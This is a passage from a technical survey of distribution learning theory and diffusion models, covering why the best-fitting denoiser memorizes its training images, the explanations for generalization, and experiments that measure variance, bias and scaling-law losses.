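- The largest distance between two members of B is at most c·ε^(1/k) times the largest distance between two members of A.

If k is 2 and c is 1, every collection has a part that is at most a tenth as wide and contains 1% of its probability. The same holds within that part, so the probability forms clusters within clusters. A smaller k means tighter clusters. Any prior over the distributions on k outcomes is sparse with dimension at most k. The same is true of any prior over normal distributions with known covariance whose mean has k unknown, bounded coordinates.

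Ripples violate the condition because no fixed k and c work for every sample size n. Stone's kind of lower bound uses a number H of ripple patterns that grows exponentially with a power of n, and any two patterns are at least a fixed fraction of the collection's full width apart. If all the patterns are equally likely, a part with the share 2/H contains at least two of them, so it is at least that fraction as wide as the full collection. The definition limits its width to c(2/H)^(1/k) times the full width, which goes to zero as H grows.

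Goyal and Póczos prove that for the hardest prior with sparse dimension k, no estimator has an average error below the order of √(k/n), in total variation or Wasserstein distance. The hard case is a die with about k faces. They also construct an estimator whose average total variation error is of order √(k ln n/n) for every such prior, provided that the ratio between the densities of any two possible populations is bounded. A weaker version allows this bound to grow, but more slowly than n.

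The upper bound holds because most of a sparse prior's probability fits into a number of balls of radius r that grows only as (1/r)^k. Choosing among the balls takes a sample proportional to the logarithm of their number, about k ln(1/r), and telling apart distributions at distance r takes about 1/r² observations. The sample size n is therefore about k ln(1/r)/r², which gives an error of about √(k ln n/n). The estimator calculates each population's probability given the prior and the data, and returns the centre of the small ball with the highest total probability.

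With k = 1,000 and ten million examples, √(k/n) is 0.01. Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold improvement takes 100 times the data, compared with more than 10^11 times for a smooth density in 19 dimensions. The faster rate is also closer to the learning curves of real image models, which Goyal and Póczos cite as their motivation.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the prior exactly, which nobody does for photographs. The paper gives no efficient algorithm and no guarantee for a learner with the wrong prior. Nobody has measured k for images, and it may grow with the number of pixels. Goyal and Póczos model such clustering with the clumps of dark matter in the universe, for which they calculate a sparse dimension of 1.2, but this is only an analogy for images. The constants can also be large, growing exponentially with the number of recorded values in one of their examples with normal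 distributions.

The theorem's average is over populations drawn at random from a prior, but a company that trains an image generator has only one population of photographs. In that case, the prior can express what the designers expect before seeing any data, and a network's architecture may favour some distributions in a similar way. The theorem then describes how well the learner does if those expectations are right.

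### Whether one number can measure difficulty

Intrinsic dimension, resilience and sparse dimension each summarize the difficulty of learning a distribution in one number, but only under their own assumptions. For classifiers, the VC dimension works in general, since a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the dimension determines the required sample size up to constant factors. Lechner and Ben-David (2023) proved in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* that no such number exists for classes of distributions.

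The requirements are weak. The number must be finite exactly when the class is learnable, and some fixed formula must turn it, the desired accuracy and the desired confidence into a sufficient sample size. Suppose such a number existed, with values 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a fixed confidence, the formula would give one curve for each value, showing how the sufficient sample size grows as the allowed error shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

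We can define a new curve whose height at error 1/j is one more than the highest of the first j curves at that error. As the error shrinks, the new curve eventually lies above every curve on the list. For any curve, however steep, there is a learnable class of distributions whose sample requirement grows at least that fast. So there is a learnable class for the new curve, but no value of the supposed number gives a large enough sample for it. The same argument rules out a real-valued number if larger values must always mean larger samples.

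A test that separates learnable classes from unlearnable ones without giving a sample size also fails if it has the usual form, which is a list of conditions that an unlearnable class meets in full, each provable from a finite part of the class. An unlearnable class, such as all distributions on the whole numbers, stays unlearnable for every j if each member is replaced by a mixture that follows it with probability 1/j and otherwise always gives zero. But all members of the new class are within 1/j of the distribution that always gives zero.

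The class for each j has a finite part that proves the j-th condition. Combining these parts gives a class that meets every condition on the list, so the test classifies it as unlearnable. But a learner can learn it to any accuracy. For an allowed error of 0.01, every distribution in the parts with j above 100 is within that error of the distribution that always gives zero. The remaining parts contain finitely many distributions, and a finite sample is enough to choose from a finite list.

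Goyal and Póczos's bounds are consistent with this theorem because they concern average error under a known prior and also require a limit on the density ratios. The theorem also does not rule out measures that are functions of the allowed error, such as Yang and Barron's count of distinguishable densities.

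## Why the best-fitting diffusion model copies its training images

The diffusion model that best fits a finite training set can generate only the images in that set. A diffusion model must therefore fit its training set imperfectly to generate new images or to benefit from any structure that photographs have.

### Learning to remove noise

Diffusion training takes an image x₀ from the training set and adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy image x and the noise level σ, and outputs a guess D(x) at the original image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared distance between D(x) and x₀. The noise ranges from barely visible to strong enough to hide almost all of the image. Many models also shrink the image as they add noise, which changes the formulas below only slightly.

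The guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each of them is given x. This average also determines the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The density at x is the average, over clean images x₀, of the normal density of the noise x − x₀. The gradient of that normal density is the density itself times (x₀ − x)/σ². Averaging over x₀ and dividing by the density at x gives

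score at x = (D(x) − x)/σ²,

which is known as Tweedie's identity. The score points from the noisy image towards the denoiser's guess.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and lowers the noise level σ in small steps. In the simplest version, lowering σ by 1% moves x 1% of the way towards D(x). If D is exact, this reverses the adding of noise. Each step takes points from the distribution of images with noise level σ to the distribution of images with slightly less noise, and at σ = 0 the points follow the distribution of the clean images. Other versions move x further towards D(x) and add fresh noise at each step, but lead to the same distribution.

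### The best fit to a finite training set

Suppose the training set consists of the images x₁, …, xₙ and the network can represent any function. We can then choose the best guess separately for each noisy image x and each noise level. Training image xᵢ produces x with a density proportional to wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)), so the best guess D minimizes Σ wᵢ|D − xᵢ|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

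D*(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Given a noisy image, the best-fitting diffusion model predicts an average of the training images, in which those closest to the noisy image count the most. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, point out that the training goal therefore conflicts with the model's purpose, which is to generate new images.

By Tweedie's identity, the best-fitting denoiser D* gives the score of a kernel density estimate that centers a normal distribution of width σ on each training image. As generation proceeds, σ shrinks to zero and the output converges to a training image. Stopping early does not prevent copying, because the output is then a training image with some noise left in it.

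### Two training points

If the training set contains only the numbers −1 and 1, the formula simplifies to D*(x) = tanh(x/σ²), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and gets steeper as the noise level σ falls. The table shows one run of the generating program, in which x = 0.5 when the noise level is 2.

| Noise level σ | Position x | Best guess D*(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
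| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At high noise levels, the guess is close to 0, the average of the two training points. As the noise level falls, the nearer point gets more of the weight, and the position moves towards it, which increases its weight further. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) identifies this feedback as the mechanism behind memorization. Once the guess has settled at 1, halving the noise level halves the position's distance from 1.

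The guess always has the same sign as x, and x moves only part of the way towards it, so a run never crosses zero. Runs that start above zero end at 1, and runs that start below zero end at −1. The starting noise is symmetric, so each outcome has probability 1/2, which is exactly the empirical distribution.

The best-fitting diffusion model also copies photographs. Buchanan and colleagues note that copying stops mattering, as measured by Wasserstein distance, once there are about d^d training examples in d dimensions, because the empirical distribution is then close to the population. That is 10 billion examples in ten dimensions and about 10^3,083 for 32-by-32-pixel grey images.

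### Falling short of the best fit

A classifier can fit every label in its training set and still label new items well. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) stress that a diffusion model that fits its training data perfectly cannot produce new images. They distinguish novelty (not copying the training data) from fidelity (matching the population distribution). For example, a program that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity.

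A very simple network can generate new samples and still be wrong. Suppose the denoiser can only multiply its input by a number, so D(x) = ax. For the training points −1 and 1, the best choice is a = 1/(1 + σ²). By Tweedie's identity, the score is then −x/(1 + σ²), which is the score of a normal distribution with variance 1 + σ². Removing the noise leaves a variance of 1, so the model generates numbers from a standard normal distribution and almost never repeats a training point.

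However, this model generates a normal distribution whatever the population looks like. If the population is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which also has variance 1, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the population stays at about 0.20 no matter how many examples the model trains on. An explanation of diffusion models must therefore account for how closely they match the population, as well as why they don't copy their training images.

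### Networks too small to store the training set

A network with too few parameters cannot represent D* for a large training set. Buchanan and colleagues studied this limit on artificial data drawn from a known distribution, an equal mixture of K clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster was a normal distribution with variance τ² in every dimension. Their denoiser had the optimal form for a mixture of M clusters. With M = K it can match the population distribution exactly, and with M = n it can store every training example as a cluster of zero width.

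For values in between, the denoiser can store M of the n training examples. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesized that training leads to copying once a denoiser that stores M examples has a lower training loss than the ideal denoiser for the population. They estimated how far each loss exceeds that of D* in high dimensions:

- The ideal denoiser for the population has an excess loss of about dτ²/(1 + τ²/σ²). It knows the clusters but not where in its cluster a training example lies, so it has to infer this from the noisy version.
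- The denoiser that stores M examples has an excess loss of about C(1 − M/n)dτ², where C is between 1 and 2. It makes almost no error on the stored examples and a large one on the others, for which it returns stored examples instead.

The two losses are equal when M/n = 1 − 1/(C(1 + τ²/σ²)). If C is 1 and the noise level σ is half the clusters' standard deviation τ, the crossover is at M = 0.8n. Training covers many noise levels, but for a given weighting of those levels, the crossover is still a fixed share of n.

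Buchanan and colleagues then trained denoisers of many sizes. They counted a generated point as a copy if its nearest training example was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. As M grew, the share of copies jumped from almost zero to almost 100%, passing one half when M was about 0.8n. They chose the weighting of noise levels to fit some of these transitions, and the fitted weighting then predicted others to within one or two clusters on average. The 0.8 therefore comes from fitting, but the theory predicted that the transition would occur at a value of M proportional to n. A similar jump occurred with simple artificial pictures made by randomly colouring images of clothing.

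Limited network size is less convincing as the main reason real image generators don't simply copy their training images. Marion and Wu argue that standard networks are large enough to memorize their training data. They trained networks with between 3 million and 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 pictures. The larger networks started copying sooner, but before that they produced better pictures than the smaller ones.

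### Stopping before copying starts

A network that could store its training set takes time to do so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 4 million parameters on training sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32×32 grayscale images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance and counted copies by the same one-third rule as Buchanan and colleagues.

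Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The first copies appeared after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. That is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training after image quality reaches its best level but before copying starts gives good images without copies. By these figures, a model trained on about 330 faces would start copying as soon as its images were good.

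The time until copying grew in proportion to n even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each picture came up equally often whatever the value of n. Copying therefore starts later with more data, but not only because each picture comes up less often during training. Networks with 1 million and 16 million parameters showed the same pattern. Larger networks reached both stages sooner, but the ratio between the two times hardly changed.

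The two-point example suggests why models start copying only late in training. At a noise level of 0.1, the best fit is D*(x) = tanh(100x), which jumps from −0.96 to 0.96 between x = −0.02 and x = 0.02. The ideal denoiser for a uniform population is almost the straight line D(x) = x over most of its range. Neural networks generally learn gradual trends before sharp jumps, so partway through training they are closer to the population's denoiser than to D*.

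Bonnaire and colleagues also analyzed a simplified network mathematically. Its first layer has fixed random values, training adjusts only the second layer, and the data follow a normal distribution, which let them calculate how fast the network learns each combination of parameters. When the network has far more parameters than examples, these combinations fall into separate fast and slow groups. Learning the fast group brings the denoiser close to the population's, in a time that does not depend on n. Learning the slow group fits individual examples, which takes time proportional to n. If n exceeds the number of parameters, this network cannot memorize the examples however long it trains.

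The experiments used a simple training algorithm, whereas most developers use one called Adam. Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two stages with Adam on artificial data, and both appeared after far fewer steps. Marion and Wu trained on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the time until memorization grew in proportion to the number of pictures. They conjecture that in practice the training set is usually so large that memorization would take longer than any reasonable training run.

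However, Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced some of their training images. Outliers and images with many duplicates are the most likely to be copied, according to work cited in *Generalization Through Variance* (Vastola, 2025). An image that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the weight in the training loss of one that occurs once, so the total number of images is a poor guide to when the model will start to copy the duplicated image.

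### Networks that use only nearby pixels

A network's design also restricts which denoisers it can represent. Many image models use convolutional networks, which calculate each output pixel from a patch of input pixels around it and apply the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It has the same form as D*, but compares patches instead of whole images. Each output pixel is an average of the central pixels of all training patches, weighted by how closely each patch matches the noisy patch around that output pixel.

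The feedback that pulls a whole picture towards one training image now acts on each patch separately, so distant parts of a picture can copy different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the final picture equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

In their simplest example, the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. D* can produce only these two pictures. The patch-based denoiser can produce any black and white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 block centred on it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. If the left and right edges of the picture count as neighbours, there are about 4.9 million such striped pictures 32 pixels wide.

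Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with trained networks by starting both from the same noise. The formula needs no training, but they chose its patch size at each noise level by measuring the trained networks. For one type of convolutional network, the formula's pictures explained a median of 90% to 96% of the variation in the network's pictures (r²) on four simple image collections. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so nothing coordinates the number of legs across the picture.

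Many image models also use attention layers, which combine information from the whole image. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the median fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for D*. Some of this model's images showed coherent objects where the formula produced only loosely assembled patches. Patches therefore explain part of what such a model produces, but not how it makes the parts fit together.

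*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the explanation to models that use discrete symbols instead of pixel values. A picture of H by W symbols, each with K possible values, has K^(HW) possible versions, but a patch of w by w symbols has only K^(w²). A finite training set therefore covers a much larger share of the possible patches than of the possible pictures, so a model can recombine patches into new pictures. This coverage shrinks as the patches grow, and a model whose patches are as large as the whole picture copies its training images again.

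### Noise in the training target

Vastola proposes a further reason why trained models do not match D*. The training target for a noisy input is the one clean image that produced it, not the average D*(x), so the same input can have different targets. In the two-point example, an input of x = 0 comes from −1 half the time and from 1 the other half, so the target has a variance of 1. In general, the variance is 1 − tanh²(x/σ²), where σ is the noise level. With σ = 0.5, it is only 0.07 at x = 0.5. The target therefore varies most in the gap between the training examples, and so does what the network learns there.

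Vastola calculated the average effect of these errors on the generated distribution. For a simple model trained on −1, 0 and 1, they usually changed the heights of the peaks at the training points and spread some probability into the gaps. The effect was larger when the model had more adjustable features per noisy training sample. The result differs from a kernel estimate with one fixed width because the errors occur at every noise level and their effects accumulate during generation.

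Filling the gaps between training points is not always an improvement. Models trained on handwritten digits without labels often generate shapes that are not digits. In some of Vastola's calculations, the errors reduced the probability between the training points. The theory leaves out most effects of training, so it cannot explain the two training times that Bonnaire and colleagues measured.

### Which explanation matters most

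Marion and Wu group the explanations into limited capacity, the training process and the design of the network. They consider the question of why large diffusion models don't memorize "largely resolved", because training stops early and the time needed to memorize grows in proportion to n. They think researchers should now study what a model learns before it starts to memorize.

Two separate groups found the same proportionality on different image collections, which supports the first part of this judgement, but their largest training set had only 32,768 pictures. Early stopping also explains only why the denoiser stays smooth. The denoiser that multiplies its input by a number is smooth too, but its outputs are wrong. Whether a half-trained network is close to the population's denoiser depends at least partly on its design, which Marion and Wu kept fixed.

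They also found signs that the training process affects fidelity in ways that no current theory explains. Smaller batches of pictures per step and higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) led to better pictures before memorization began. In some runs, the distance between the generated and real pictures fell, rose and fell again during training, whether the real pictures came from the training set or a separate test set. They did not see this pattern in similar experiments on ImageNet.

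### A nearly minimax rate

A suitably restricted diffusion model comes close to the best possible rate for smooth densities. Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, prove this under the following conditions:

- The population has a density on a d-dimensional cube, and the density stays between two positive limits there.
- The density has smoothness s, in a sense that also allows some densities with jumps.
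- Close to the edges of the cube, the density is infinitely differentiable, with a limit on every derivative.
- The speed at which the model adds noise varies smoothly and stays between two positive limits.
- The network's size is a prescribed function of n, and training finds the network of that size with the lowest loss.

The expected total variation distance between the model distribution and the population is then at most a constant times n^(−s/(2s+d)) · (ln n)^((5d+8s)/(2d)). This is the best possible rate except for the logarithmic factor.

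That factor can be large. For d = 10 and s = 2, with the constant set to one, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^47. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information about smaller samples. The theorem shows how the error eventually shrinks, but not how large it is for a real training set.

Oko and colleagues prove that the error in Wasserstein distance shrinks at a rate of n^(−(s+1−δ)/(2s+d)) for any fixed δ above zero, which is almost the best possible for three or more dimensions. To achieve this rate, they divide the noise levels into intervals and train a separate network for each. Noisier data have a smoother density, so a smaller network can learn their score more accurately. Errors at low noise levels are larger, but they move the generated item only a short distance. If the data lie on a flat subspace, its dimension replaces d in the rate.

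### Network size as a smoothing width

In the proof, the network's size determines how much the model smooths the data, as the width of the bumps does for a kernel estimate. The network represents the population's density as a sum of B fixed bumps, and its number of parameters is proportional to B, up to logarithmic factors. If the bumps are spread evenly over the cube, each has a width of about B^(−1/d). The squared error of the score then has two parts:

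- With B bumps, the network can match the true score only up to a squared error of about B^(−2s/d).
- Estimating about B parameters from n examples adds a squared error of about B/n.

As with a kernel estimate, the best B makes the two parts equal, up to constant factors. That value is B = n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives the bumps the best kernel width, n^(−1/(2s+d)), and leads to the same rate. The table shows the calculation for ten dimensions, s = 2 and ten million examples, without constants and logarithmic factors.

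| Bumps B | Squared error from limited size | Squared error from limited data | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 10^5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 10^6 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10^7 | 0.002 | 1 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the network has as many bumps as there are training examples. A network of the best size has 100 examples per bump, so it cannot store them all. This protection against copying almost disappears in high dimensions. For colour pictures with 3,072 values, s = 2 and a million examples, the formula gives about 1.02 examples per bump and a typical error of 0.99.

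Marion and Wu doubt that theorems of this kind explain the success of diffusion models, because practical networks are large enough to memorize and developers stop training before it reaches the lowest loss. Oko and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may favour networks that behave like smaller ones. Training time would then play the role of B, and shorter training would produce a smoother distribution.

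Either way, what keeps the model from copying its training images also introduces a systematic error. This error makes up half of the squared error at the best size in the table, and averaging many models trained on separate samples would not remove it. By the theorem, the total error shrinks as the amount of data increases, provided the network grows at the right rate.

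## Experiments that measure the remaining error

Nobody knows the population distribution of photographs or text, so experiments can only partly measure a model's error. Differences between two models trained on separate samples from the same source come from variance. The loss on held-out data includes the whole error plus an unknown constant. A classifier that can tell generated items from real ones gives a lower bound on the error.

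### Models trained on separate samples

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, trained pairs of denoisers on small versions of the CelebA faces. They removed duplicates and gave the two denoisers in each pair separate sets of 1 to 100,000 pictures. They then generated a face with each denoiser, starting from the same noise.

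With up to 100 training pictures, each denoiser reproduced pictures from its own set, so the two faces were unrelated. With 1,000, the faces resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two denoisers produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble anything in either training set. They also removed noise equally well from training pictures and new ones.

The comparison measures variance but not bias. In each model, the value of a pixel in the generated face equals its average over all possible training sets plus a deviation that depends on that model's own set. Subtracting one model's value from the other's cancels the average, including any bias the models share, and leaves only the deviations. The mean squared difference is therefore twice the variance, and half of that difference is the variance part of a model's squared error.

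As an extreme case, two denoisers that only multiply their input by a number agree almost perfectly when trained on separate large samples, even if the population is far from the normal distribution that both generate.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues accordingly treat good picture quality as only a rough sign of low bias. They also prove that

KL divergence ≤ ∫ [E(σ) − E*(σ)] σ^(−3) dσ,

where E(σ) is the model's mean squared error in removing noise of standard deviation σ, and E*(σ) is the smallest possible error. A denoiser with no excess error at any noise level therefore generates exactly the population distribution. Excess error at low noise counts most, since σ^(−3) is 1,000 times larger at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. Nobody knows E* for photographs, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for bias in artificial pictures whose best denoiser is approximately known. Their networks came close to the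 best denoiser on pictures made of smooth regions with smooth outlines. On pictures that lie on a low-dimensional surface, the networks left in some noise that the best denoiser would have removed.

### Simple statistics behind the agreement

Much of the agreement between models has a simple source. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained two types of network on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. The same starting noise led to similar faces across both sets and both types of network. They then repeated the process with a denoiser that uses only the average picture μ and the covariance Σ of the pixel values:

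D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)^(−1)(x − μ).

This linear denoiser also produced similar-looking faces from the same noise. Two large sets of faces have nearly the same average and covariance, so they give nearly the same linear denoiser. When Wang and colleagues split the pictures so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the trained networks agreed much less.

The averages and covariances only partly explain how closely the faces agreed across the two sets. Faces closer to the linear denoiser's version agreed more, but the correlation was only 0.24. The trained networks also disagreed by much more than the linear theory predicts.

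The linear denoiser also shows how a small sample causes bias. In a direction where the pictures have variance λ, it multiplies the noisy picture's deviation from the average by λ/(λ + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. If the covariance is estimated from a finite sample, the denoiser acts on average as if the noise variance were a larger number, κ. For data with variance 1 in every direction and twice as many examples as dimensions, κ is about 0.02 when σ² is 0.01. In a direction where the data and the noise have equal variance, the correct factor is 1/2, but doubling the noise variance reduces it to 1/3.

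Limited data therefore pull generated pictures towards the average picture, mostly in the directions with little variation, which carry the fine detail. Networks trained on 3,000 faces produced pictures that resembled an average face, with smooth skin and plain backgrounds. The variation in the generated faces matched that of the real ones only when the networks were trained on about 30,000 pictures. Comparing two models cannot reveal this error, because both have it.

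### How much one picture reveals about the training set

*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) measures variance on a larger scale. It considers many models, each trained on a different sample of the same size, and a mixture that picks one of them at random for each picture. The model information is the average KL divergence from a single model to this mixture, which measures how much one generated picture reveals about which model produced it. If all the models have the same distribution, it is zero. If each model copies its own training set, one picture identifies the model and the model information is infinite, so the paper calculates it for pictures with a tiny amount of noise added.

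The calculation adds up, over all noise levels, the squared differences between one model's score and the mixture's. Four models were enough to estimate this sum. The researchers used two of them to stand in for the mixture and compared the other two with it. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the estimates from four models were on average 7% higher than those from ten.

The main experiment used ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Pai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on training sets of twelve sizes, from 10 to 100,000 pictures. They later added a set of 250,000 for the largest network. The table gives the largest network's results in nats, the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms.

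| Training pictures | Share of outputs that are copies | Model information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 74,700 |
| 400 | 17% | 41,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 14,200 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1,098 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 395 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 240 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 221 |

The estimate is 218 nats even when every model trains on the same 1.27 million pictures, because the models start from different random parameters and the method slightly overestimates. Subtracting 218 leaves 880 nats at 4,000 pictures, 177 at 16,000 and 22 at 100,000. Between 4,000 and 40,000 pictures, this remainder falls as n^(−1.02). For the smaller networks, the exponent is between −0.91 and −0.96.

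This is close to 1/n, the rate at which the KL divergence falls for a die. Pai and colleagues derived the same rate for normally distributed data in d dimensions and a model that copies the covariance of its sample. For large n, the model information is about d²/(4n). The covariance has about d²/2 separate entries, so each contributes about 1/(2n).

Two models may draw faces or dogs that look alike to us even though a precise enough test could tell their outputs apart, so similar-looking pictures do not imply a small total variation distance. Pai and colleagues prove that if the model information is I, the probability a model gives to any event differs from the mixture's by at most √(I/2) on average. At 22 nats this bound is about 3.3, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. For the bound to fall to 0.1, the model information would have to fall to 0.02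 nats, which would take more than 100 million pictures if the 1/n decline continued.

### New pictures that are blurred

Pai and colleagues also measured picture quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). If μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the image features for real pictures (r) and generated ones (g), the score is

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)).

Lower scores are better. The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances.

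As the training set grew, the FID first improved, then became much worse just as copying stopped, and then improved again. On CIFAR-10, the largest network had an FID of 30.6 after training on 710 pictures, when 61% of its outputs were copies. With 2,900 pictures, almost none were copies, but the FID was 89.2. It fell to 23.1 with 6,500 pictures and 7.8 with all 50,000. The pictures generated at the peak were new but blurred, which fits the pull towards the average that Wang and colleagues describe. Copies of sharp photographs scored better than new, blurred pictures, so a good FID with a small training set can be a sign of copying.

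The number of pictures at which copying ends grew only slowly with network size. In the formula Pai and colleagues fitted to ImageNet, the transition is centred on about 350 pictures for the smallest network and 836 for the largest, which has 12 times as many parameters. When fitted only to the three smaller networks, the formula predicted the largest network's results reasonably well. For 250,000 pictures, it predicted a model information of 235 nats and an FID of 33.5, and the measured values were 221 and 28.5.

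The FID of 28.5 is still far above the 5.3 between two separate sets of 8,192 real ImageNet pictures. With 250,000 training pictures, the model information was only 3 nats above its value for models trained on identical data. The choice of training set therefore made little difference at that size, and most of the remaining gap in FID is probably error that the models share.

### Leaning towards the training set without copying

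The usual test for copies only finds outputs that are very close to a single training picture. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) looked for a weaker dependence that they call structural memorization. A model shows it when its results on training pictures differ systematically from its results on new ones, whether or not it copies any. They added the same amount of noise to both kinds of picture and measured how much worse the model was at removing it from the new ones.

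This gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets, on both ImageNet and the CIFAR collections. It was largest at intermediate noise levels. When there is a lot of noise, the best guess is close to the average of all pictures, and when there is very little, the noisy picture is already close to the original. In between, the denoiser that best fits the training set moves its guess toward the nearest training pictures, which helps only if the original is one of them. With long enough training, the error on new pictures began to rise while the error on training pictures kept falling. So the errors that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found to be equal with 100,000 faces might not stay equal if a larger network trained for longer.

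Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the model's predictions of the finished picture partway through generation. They compared the features of each prediction with those of the 20 most similar training pictures and the 20 most similar held-out pictures of the same class. The predictions were closer to the training pictures, and this bias grew with training time and network size. Similarity to the held-out pictures grew too, so the models were also getting closer to the population.

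The model's guesses during generation also resembled real pictures of either kind less than its guesses from real pictures with added noise did. This difference is further evidence of remaining error, though longer training narrowed it.

Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 with the training set divided into different numbers of classes. As the classes became narrower, the model depended more on its training set, as shown by a wider gap between new and training pictures. Narrower classes have fewer examples each, so learning the distribution of one class resembles learning from a smaller training set.

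### Why the loss does not reveal the error

A language model's loss on held-out text measures variance and bias together, but it also contains the unpredictability of the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the exact relationship:

expected loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence from the data to the model.

The entropy is the expected loss of a forecaster who uses the true probabilities, and the KL divergence is the extra expected loss from using the model's probabilities instead. In the parcel example, the population's entropy is 1.040 nats and model A's KL divergence is 0.173 nats, so model A's expected loss is 1.213 nats. Someone who knows only the total cannot tell how much of it a better model could remove.

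The loss does show which of two models is better, because the entropy is the same for both and the difference between their expected losses therefore equals the difference between their KL divergences. Any model's expected loss is also an upper limit on the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that if training succeeds completely, the KL divergence goes to zero and the loss approaches the entropy.

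One way to estimate the entropy is to see where the loss levels off as models get larger. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models that predict images one colour value at a time, as a language model predicts text. The loss fit a constant plus a term that shrank as a power of the model's size. The researchers interpreted the constant as the entropy and the other term as the KL divergence. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would be exact.

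The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" put the loss of a billion-parameter model about 4 nats per picture above the constant term in the fitted loss for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, and about 360 nats above it for 32 by 32. The paper calls the 8 by 8 models nearly perfect. That is true per colour value, where the excess is only 0.02 nats, but the excess adds up to 4 nats over the 192 values in a picture. Two normal distributions whose means are 2.8 standard deviations apart have a KL divergence of 4 nats and a total variation distance of 0.84.

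Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy for language. A power law without a constant term fitted the available results, but it cannot hold forever because it would eventually give a loss below the entropy.

Small changes in the measurements can greatly change the estimated constant. Suppose a model's loss is 2.00, and it falls to 1.90 with ten times the data and 1.82 with a hundred times. The curve through these points has a constant of 1.50, and the last model's loss is 0.32 above it, which is its estimated error. If the last loss were 1.83 instead, the constant would be 1.67 and the estimated error only 0.16. Halving the error would take about 1,300 times as much data on the first curve and about 90 times as much on the second.

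Recent work still uses both kinds of formula. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits the loss of standard language models with a power of the computation and no constant. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced a formula with a constant for language models in 2022, which *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies to data on gene activity:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

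where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are fitted constants. In this formula, more data cannot reduce the term that depends on the network's size.

The loss of a diffusion model also has a floor, because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates this floor separately instead of inferring it from the curve. For networks of 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the loss above the floor was proportional to the computation raised to the power −0.014, so ten times the computation removes only about 3% of that excess.

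### Learning curves

Image quality improves much faster with data than in the worst case considered by theory. Zhengyang Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how the FID of diffusion models falls with computation, and how much data the best training runs use at each level of computation. From these, Goyal and Póczos calculate that FID falls as about n^(−0.54). They also cite fits by Henighan and colleagues in which the loss, after subtracting a constant, falls as n^(−0.3) for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels and n^(−0.26) for 16 by 16.

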